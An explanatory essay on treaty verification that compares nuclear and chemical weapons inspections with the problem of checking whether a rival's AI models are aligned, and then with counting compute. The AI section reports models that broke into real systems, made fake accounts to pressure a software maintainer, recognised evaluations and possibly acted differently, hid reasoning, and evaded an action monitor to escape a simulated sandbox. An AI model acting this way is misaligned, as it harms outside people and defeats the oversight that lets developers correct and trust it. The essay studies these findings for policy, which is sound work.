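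At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder collected inside the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the trapped powder only to within about 15 per cent, so the agency could not rule out a theft of 8 kg. After the discrepancy became public, the operator spent about $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. Nobody seems to have stolen any plutonium, but reducing the discrepancy to that level took more than two years.

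At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a closed chamber. The leak began in 2004, and nobody noticed the loss for about eight months, far too long to meet a one-month detection goal. Lyman treats the case as a failure because the operator had boasted of keeping accounts in nearly real time. But the accountants did notice the discrepancy before the safety staff, who were relying on several instruments that did not work.

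### Seals, cameras and random checks

Because the accounts alone are too coarse, the agency also tries to detect any movement of material between measurements. Inspectors measure a container once, then close it with a seal that shows whether it has been opened. Some seals use a loop of optical fibre and record every break electronically. Cameras record storage halls and doorways while the inspectors are away. A worker may snap a seal by accident, so a broken seal does not prove theft, and inspectors have to measure the contents again.

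Enrichment plants need a different kind of check, because an operator could rearrange the machines to make highly enriched uranium from unrecorded material. Baker notes that inspectors can visit these plants at short notice, and that they also make randomly timed inspections to check deliveries.

A dishonest operator could also leave the books unchanged and take material out of containers, in the hope that nobody opens the right ones. The inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose containers at random. The glossary gives the number they need:

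n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

- N is the number of containers.
- d is the number that the operator would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity.
- β is the acceptable chance of missing all the falsified ones.

If 1,000 containers hold 0.4 kg of plutonium each, a thief has to empty 20 of them to get 8 kg. To keep the chance of missing all 20 to 10 per cent, inspectors must check 1,000 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/20</sup>), or 109 containers. If each container held 4 kg, the thief would need to empty only two.

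| Containers falsified, out of 1,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | Checks for 90% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 109 | 206 |
| 2 | 293 | 684 | 900 |

Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material, because the gain from further measurements soon shrinks. The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks a falsified container will recognise it. This is easy if the container is empty, but if the thief has skimmed 1 per cent from every container, only a very precise measurement will show it. Inspectors therefore check many containers with a quick radiation reading and send samples from a few to a laboratory.

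### Iraq's secret programme

All these methods start from what the state has declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and through the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors, and the count matched Iraq's declaration. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a separate industry to enrich uranium for a bomb.

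Part of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Elsewhere, Iraq was installing large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. Foreign intelligence agencies had also missed most of this. When the air war began in January 1991, the allied target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than 20.

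The ceasefire gave the inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 they photographed trucks hurrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the uranium from its declared, safeguarded fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could react. Inspectors came in November and found all the fuel in place, because Iraq had not yet begun to cut it up. Allied bombing stopped the project two months later. Material accountancy would probably have revealed the diversion at the next visit, but Iraq was relying on the time between visits to make the bomb.

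### The Additional Protocol

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could do some of this under its existing agreements. In 1992, for example, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times and that its declaration was false. The agency used an old right to request "special inspections" of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the agency could not force its way in. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

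The agency needed new consent for wider routine access, and in 1997 its members approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, a state that accepts it has to report on all its nuclear activities, from uranium mines to waste, and give inspectors short-notice access to suspect sites. The notice is usually 24 hours, but can be as little as two when inspectors are already at the site. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of single specks of uranium. It is difficult to clean a building well enough to defeat this test. The inspected state can use managed access to protect commercial and other secrets.

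More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and the agency can conclude less about states without one. According to the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material in 72 countries with a protocol remained in peaceful use. It was still looking into possible undeclared activity in another 60 countries with a protocol. For 45 countries without one, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

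Even the protocol does not let inspectors search a country freely for hidden plants. They need a reason to choose a site. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret site.

### Iran in 2026

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another at Fordow in 2009, each before inspectors had seen it.

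On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but that morning Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

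The agency has also lost track of Iran's most sensitive stock. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency's estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025. The uranium was enriched to 60 per cent, so it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months.

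A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Access seemed closer in June, when the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). A Euronews (2026) headline quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that inspections were "going to happen". However, no inspections took place at the damaged sites. In the autumn quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

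In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, Reuters, 2026). Both could be right. Inspectors who find surviving uranium also learn where it is, and Iran has reason to fear that its attackers would use that information. This is a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. But a government that wanted to keep the uranium for a bomb would give the same explanation, and without access the agency cannot tell which motive is the real one.

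### Sorting chemicals by use and quantity

Uranium and plutonium have few civilian users, but every industrial country has thousands of chemical plants, too many for inspectors to account for every kilogram of material. A factory that makes pesticides also has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a separate body in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Like the ban on biological weapons, it forbids any toxic chemical that a state holds for hostile purposes, including those not yet invented. But it also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with quantities that determine which plants have to report and which can be inspected.

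| Group | Examples | A plant must report above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with very few other uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Any amount, except some research below 100 g | All reported sites |
| Schedule 2: risky chemicals with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
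| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and work on protective equipment. The limits are looser for chemicals with more commercial use. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, and a 100 g limit would put half the industry under inspection. The last row of the table covers plants that make no listed chemicals but could switch to making them.

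On a routine visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for the two groups below it. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry visits a year and nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so an average site could expect a visit about once in 20 years, though inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants more often. These visits can deter a company from misreporting but are unlikely to catch a factory that made nerve gas for a few weeks and then cleaned up.

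### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Unlike the drug companies, which fought the biological protocol, chemical companies helped to write these rules, partly to protect their reputation. Western firms had sold Iraq materials for the gas it used against Iran, and in 1989 the press revealed that a West German company had helped Libya to build a poison-gas factory. Later that year, at a conference in Canberra, industry representatives from many countries promised to support a ban.

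The convention also threatened the sales of chemical companies whose countries stayed out. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. While the US Senate was considering the convention, the American chemical industry estimated that staying out could cost about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Trial inspections eased much of the remaining worry. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments sent practice teams into working chemical plants, often with company staff helping to plan the visit. Companies learned which records inspectors needed, and negotiators learned which demands would stop production or expose a recipe. The results shaped the final procedures. For example, an OPCW team can set its chemical analyser to report only matches with a list of relevant compounds, so it does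 not reveal what else is in the sample.

Like the later biological trials, these exercises could not show how often inspectors would catch cheating. But the chemical exercises worked better because the traces inspectors found were easier to interpret. A trace of sarin in a paint factory needs explaining, but a disease-causing bacterium may be in a vaccine factory for legitimate work.

The United States accepted inspections with exceptions. US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no sample leave the country for analysis. Critics pointed out that other governments could copy both rules.

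### Watching the stockpiles burn

The convention is strongest with declared weapons. Members had to list their stocks, and inspectors checked the lists and sealed or tagged the munitions. While a destruction plant was operating, a team stayed on site around the clock, watching the weapons go in and checking measurements and camera recordings.

Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons is much easier than accounting for nuclear material at a reprocessing plant. The stock only shrinks, none of it has to go back to civilian use, and inspectors can count shells. The owner also has few secrets left to protect in weapons it is about to burn.

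Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks, a rocket in Kentucky, on 7 July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, mostly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely was slow and expensive. Inspectors could see the delay, so it caused little suspicion.

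### Challenge inspections and managed access

The convention relies on challenge inspections for everything undeclared. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection it thinks frivolous, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, allows an inspection only if its own executive council approves it.

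The 1984 US draft had gone even further, calling for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union was expected to reject them, but it accepted the principle in 1987. US officials then began to worry about their own secret sites, much as they did in the missile talks. Britain held practice inspections at some of its most sensitive military bases and concluded that it could let inspectors in if it controlled what they saw. The convention adopted this approach, known as managed access.

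The hosts of a challenge inspection get at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The team can soon begin checking vehicles that leave the site, but the hosts may take up to 108 hours after its arrival to let it inside. The inspection can last 84 hours. The hosts may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computers, and restrict the analysis of samples to banned chemicals. They may also limit the team to some of the rooms, which the team picks at random. As under the test-ban treaty, hosts who withhold something must try to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

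The sampling formula from nuclear safeguards shows how much the room limit can weaken an inspection. If the evidence is in only one of a site's 200 rooms, inspectors have to see 180 rooms for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If the work has left traces in ten rooms, they have to see only 42 for the same chance. Managed access is therefore a reasonable compromise for a production line, which spreads traces around, but much less so for a single laboratory bench.

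No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the hosts used the 108 hours to hide evidence, the accused state can claim to be innocent. These are good reasons for caution in any single case, but after almost 30 years without a request, the threat of a challenge inspection probably deters very little.

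### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and despite the country's civil war, foreign ships had carried away the last of them by June 2014.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not reported, and it changed its account repeatedly over the following decade. Investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because water companies and factories use enormous amounts of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

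A special decision gave inspectors in Syria the legal power to visit any site that another OPCW member identified as suspicious, but they depended on the government for documents, witnesses and safe passage. This changed only when President Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in. By the following spring, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

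Russia's case involved much smaller quantities. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. A woman later died after coming across the discarded perfume bottle that had held the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

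No Novichok agents were on the schedules at the time. Members added several in 2019, but after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, OPCW laboratories found a related compound that was still unlisted. The general ban covered both poisonings anyway. The lists matter for routine inspections, which would not have found an amount of poison small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

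### Declared stocks and secret work

Nuclear and chemical inspections are both good at confirming what a state has declared, provided that inspectors can count it or watch it being destroyed. Nuclear inspections are weakest at large plants that handle plutonium in liquid form, where the measurement error is larger than the amount needed for a bomb. The main weakness of chemical inspections is the number of factories they have to cover.

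Nuclear inspectors have some advantages over chemical inspectors in detecting secret work. Enrichment needs specialised equipment from a small number of suppliers, and it leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. A chemical plant can use common equipment, and a small batch of nerve agent needs only a competent laboratory. But an army that wanted to fight with gas would need many tonnes of it, along with shells, storage and training, and other states would have a fair chance of noticing. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore protects much better against chemical warfare than against assassination.

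Routine inspections seldom provided the first clue to secret work, but they made it harder for Iraq to build a bomb. The IAEA was counting Iraq's reactor fuel, so Iraq could not secretly use it for a bomb over several years. It had to build a second, hidden industry with its own uranium supply, factories and foreign purchases, and spent about a decade on this without producing a bomb. A state does not need a hidden industry to make a few grams of nerve agent.

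## Why a rival state cannot yet check that an AI model is aligned

Inspectors have done best with things they could count, weigh or watch burn. An agreement on advanced AI might have to cover whether a model is aligned with what its developers or users intend, which is much less tangible.

A government could have good reason to want to check that a rival's AI models are aligned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that keeps its own AI systems under control may still face the same dangers from other states' systems, and will have weakened its own industry. The treaty record suggests four questions to ask about any proof the rival might offer.

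| Question | Where the answer was yes | Where the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the parties agree on a definition? | SALT II counted every missile of a type that had flown with several warheads | The Moscow Treaty never settled which warheads were "deployed" |
| Is there a sign that the inspected party cannot fake? | Radioactive debris proves that an explosion was nuclear | The same fermenter can make vaccine or a weapon |
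| Does the finding still hold after the inspectors leave? | A destroyed missile stays destroyed | A clean fermenter can make a weapon within days |
| Can a state show it without giving away secrets? | New START inspectors counted warheads under covers | Britain in the 1930s could not open its depots without revealing how weak it was |

### Whose intentions count

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment as whether a model reliably does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. This definition works well enough for investigating an accident. During one of the institute's tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer,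 though nobody had intended it to do either.

A treaty would need a different definition. A military model that broke into a rival's power grid on its government's orders would be aligned in the institute's sense, because it would be doing what its users wanted. Certifying that model as aligned would do little to reassure the rival. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", so two governments could read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. Like the ban on biological weapons, which is defined by purpose, a rule on alignment would depend on intentions that an inspector cannot see.

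Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that people use "scheming" to mean different things. It asks instead whether a model ever tries to subvert the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. A developer should be able to say that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never tried it while in use inside the company, and that someone would notice if the model began to reason towards it. These narrower claims are much closer to something a treaty could use, but the ones about training and internal use depend on the developer's own records, which a rival could not reconstruct by questioning the finished model.

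Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running unnoticed through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate risk, which it judges to be low. A company may reasonably believe that its own staff are unlikely to engineer misalignment, but a rival government could not start from that assumption, because verification is supposed to catch deliberate deception.

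### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose the two governments did agree on what counts as a failure, and inspectors ran 3,000 tests without seeing one. If the model fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would give the model only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

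(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3,000</sup> ≈ 0.001

The tests therefore put an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. At that rate, a model would fail a million times in a billion uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
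| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Most of a model's failures might be harmless, but the rare serious ones would matter for a treaty. Even if the model never failed, inspectors would need to run about three billion tests without a serious failure to be confident that such failures occur no more than once in a billion uses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model. Anthropic's records suggest how badly this assumption can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, that found four cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission. An inspector who read 3,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about one chance in 40,000 of seeing any of the four.

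All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built and where a mistake had left the model connected to the internet. Failures may not be rare in a setting like that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the setting, and an inspector has to think of the right setting before testing the model in it.

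Even a developer can miss incidents in its own files. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents, because the search left out some tests that also had internet access. A foreign inspector would presumably see far less than the developer.

### Models that recognise a test

The bound of 0.1 per cent holds only if a model behaves the same way under inspection as in ordinary use. A missile's weight does not change when an inspector looks at it, but recent models often recognise tests and could behave differently during them.

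In December 2026 the institute published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

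In the worst case, a model would never fail when it suspected a test. If such a model otherwise failed once in 100 uses, and it suspected 96 per cent of the 3,000 tests, only the other 120 could reveal a failure. It would have about a 30 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 (0.99<sup>120</sup>), compared with practically no chance if it behaved normally throughout. A clean record would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5 per cent in ordinary use, or 25 million failures in a billion uses.

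Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. An inspector would need an estimate of whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but there is little public evidence on this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to some choice the model made in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

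Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Both have far better access to the models than a rival state would have.

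A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That is sensible, but it helps an inspector only when a model misbehaves in the test.

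### Written reasoning and internal activity

Inspectors could examine a model's reasoning as well as its behaviour, because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

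Checking alignment is hard partly because models now need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. Earlier models in the study could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes or less. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a researcher tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

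In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. This was a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works in many cases, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An inspector who doesn't know those limits cannot work out a detection threshold.

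The most promising evidence may come from interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal activity, they would have evidence similar to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors wipe from walls, which are very hard to remove or fake.

A rival state cannot yet check that a model is aligned by examining its internals. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. The field is making progress on the practical problems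 both teams turned to. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic can also use such tools on a model it built, with access to the training records and no wish to fool itself. A rival would use them on a model whose owner might have prepared it for the inspection. Success on Anthropic's own model is good evidence that the tools detect something real, but weaker evidence that they would work for a rival.

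### How long a certificate would last

Even a perfect inspection would cover only one version of a model in one setting. Once American and Soviet crews had crushed or burned a missile, inspectors did not need to check it again. But a developer can quickly copy a model's weights, leave the approved copy where the inspectors saw it, and run another copy somewhere else.

The developer can also retrain the copy. Further training changes the weights, and therefore the behaviour that the inspectors tested, usually for a small fraction of the cost of building the model. Baker and colleagues study verification methods for work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. They say these methods might confirm that 90 per cent of a model's training data complied with a rule, but not necessarily all of it, because a violation in the remainder could need very little compute. A small amount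 of later training could escape notice for the same reason.

Different instructions can make a model dangerous even if its weights stay the same. Developers normally give a model standing instructions about its role and what it may do, and the same model may be harmless as a customer-service assistant but dangerous when told to attack a network. The same weights can also run with or without safeguards. In the July incident, the institute was testing Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, which was a legitimate way to measure what the model could do.

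Technical methods for proving which model a computer is running could work like the seals on nuclear containers. Inspectors could use them to detect that a model had changed since its inspection, but not whether the change had made it less aligned, so they would have to repeat their tests. Developers change their models so often that the test results might rarely apply to the latest version.

### What the inspectors would take home

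Good tests require extensive access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught several recent incidents because these arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's private use of a model before release, and many depend on the procedures around it. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to something close to this, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

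Those evaluators would be specialists whom the company had agreed to let in. A rival state's inspectors with an employee's access could learn how the company trains its models and where its defences are weak. If they copied the weights, they would have the model itself, as if the American inspectors at Votkinsk had been able to take home a working missile. Under Coe and Vaynman's second test, inspection must not give the inspecting state too much to gain by leaving the agreement. A full alignment inspection would probably fail that test.

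The inspecting state would have secrets to protect too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national-security information. If the inspectors share their questions in advance, the developer can prepare the model for them, but if they keep the questions secret, the developer has to let a foreign government run unknown material on its most valuable system.

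Managed access might ease this, for example if the tests ran on a sealed computer that released only the score. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build such arrangements, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or are untested against serious attempts to defeat them. They also warn that even perfect tests would not help if inspectors could not run them confidentially or did not know that another model existed.

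### Narrower claims that a state could check

Much of the difficulty disappears if inspectors check narrower claims instead of whether a model is aligned. Baker and colleagues divide the job into such claims, for example that a declared model produced certain outputs or got a certain result in an evaluation.

| Claim | What a check could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the model we declared | The weights match the ones the inspectors saw | Whether those weights were safe to begin with |
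| It passed a named test | It reached the agreed score under the agreed conditions | Whether it behaves the same elsewhere, and whether the test measures the right thing |
| We test every large model before wide release | The developer followed the procedure for the models it declared | Whether the procedure works, and whether there are other models |
| Our monitors found no sign of deception | Particular tools raised no alarm | Anything those tools cannot detect |

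Such claims would still be useful. They would make cheating more complicated, as Tucker thought the biological weapons protocol could, and give other states something specific to challenge. But Baker and colleagues separate compliance with a technical rule from the rule's purpose. A state could prove that its model scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous behaviour, but someone would still have to show that the limit kept people safe.

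A better argument for optimism is that a state has its own reasons to want aligned models. A model that subverts its developers threatens them first, unlike a hidden missile, which helps the country that hides it. Rivals have sometimes cooperated on dangers of this sort without much checking. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Governments might share some alignment methods in the same way. But a government that wanted its models to be safe could still cut its safety tests short if it feared losing a race, and its rival would have no good way of knowing.

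### Human control of military AI

In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments reached an understanding about AI that does not address alignment. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

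The promise is about what armed forces will do, so checking it does not require knowing what a model would do if left alone. It still raises the same four questions. Bessent's account does not define a "major" action or specify how much a person has to do to count as involved, so an officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds might qualify. Satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program ordered a strike. A software update could remove the approval step the day after an inspection. Inspectors who examined the command system closely enough to find that step would also learn how the other side plans its attacks.

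The two countries had made a similar promise in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises may do some good as norms, because they give officers and officials a standard to cite against a reckless proposal, and neither government wants to lose control of its own forces. But if one side handed a major decision to a machine, the other would probably learn of it from an accident or a defector, as the world learned about the Soviet germ programme.

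## Counting chips and computation: how an AI agreement could be checked

Most detailed proposals for verifying an agreement on advanced AI rely on checking compute, because inspectors could count the chips that trained a rival's model but cannot yet certify that the model is aligned. Compute would serve as a stand-in, much as missile silos did under SALT. Governments would declare their AI chips and report what they had used them for, and inspectors would compare those reports with what they found.

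### Why compute is easier to count than models

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders have a chance of noticing them. Few companies can make the chips, so governments can influence who gets them. Computation can also be measured in units, unlike alignment. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these properties make compute more practical to regulate than training data, algorithms or finished models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in an Oxford University report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that hardware should remain relevant even if AI methods change, because every model needs hardware to run.

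In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominated advanced chipmaking. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Some governments already regulate AI by the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both relied on the companies' own figures. A UN science brief (2025) warns that such reports do not replace outside verification.

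### How much computation a training run takes

The total depends on four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

- Chips is the number of chips working on the run.
- Peak speed is the most operations that one chip can perform per second.
- Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.
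- Time is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the European threshold. It has 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly that of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform 30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. The run takes 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) seconds, or about 96 days.

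An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can set an upper limit on how much computation they performed. In 96 days, these 30,000 chips could not perform more than 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at full speed. Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to misreport. If the developer declared 30 per cent but achieved 40, it could hide a quarter of its computation, or 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inside a declared run.

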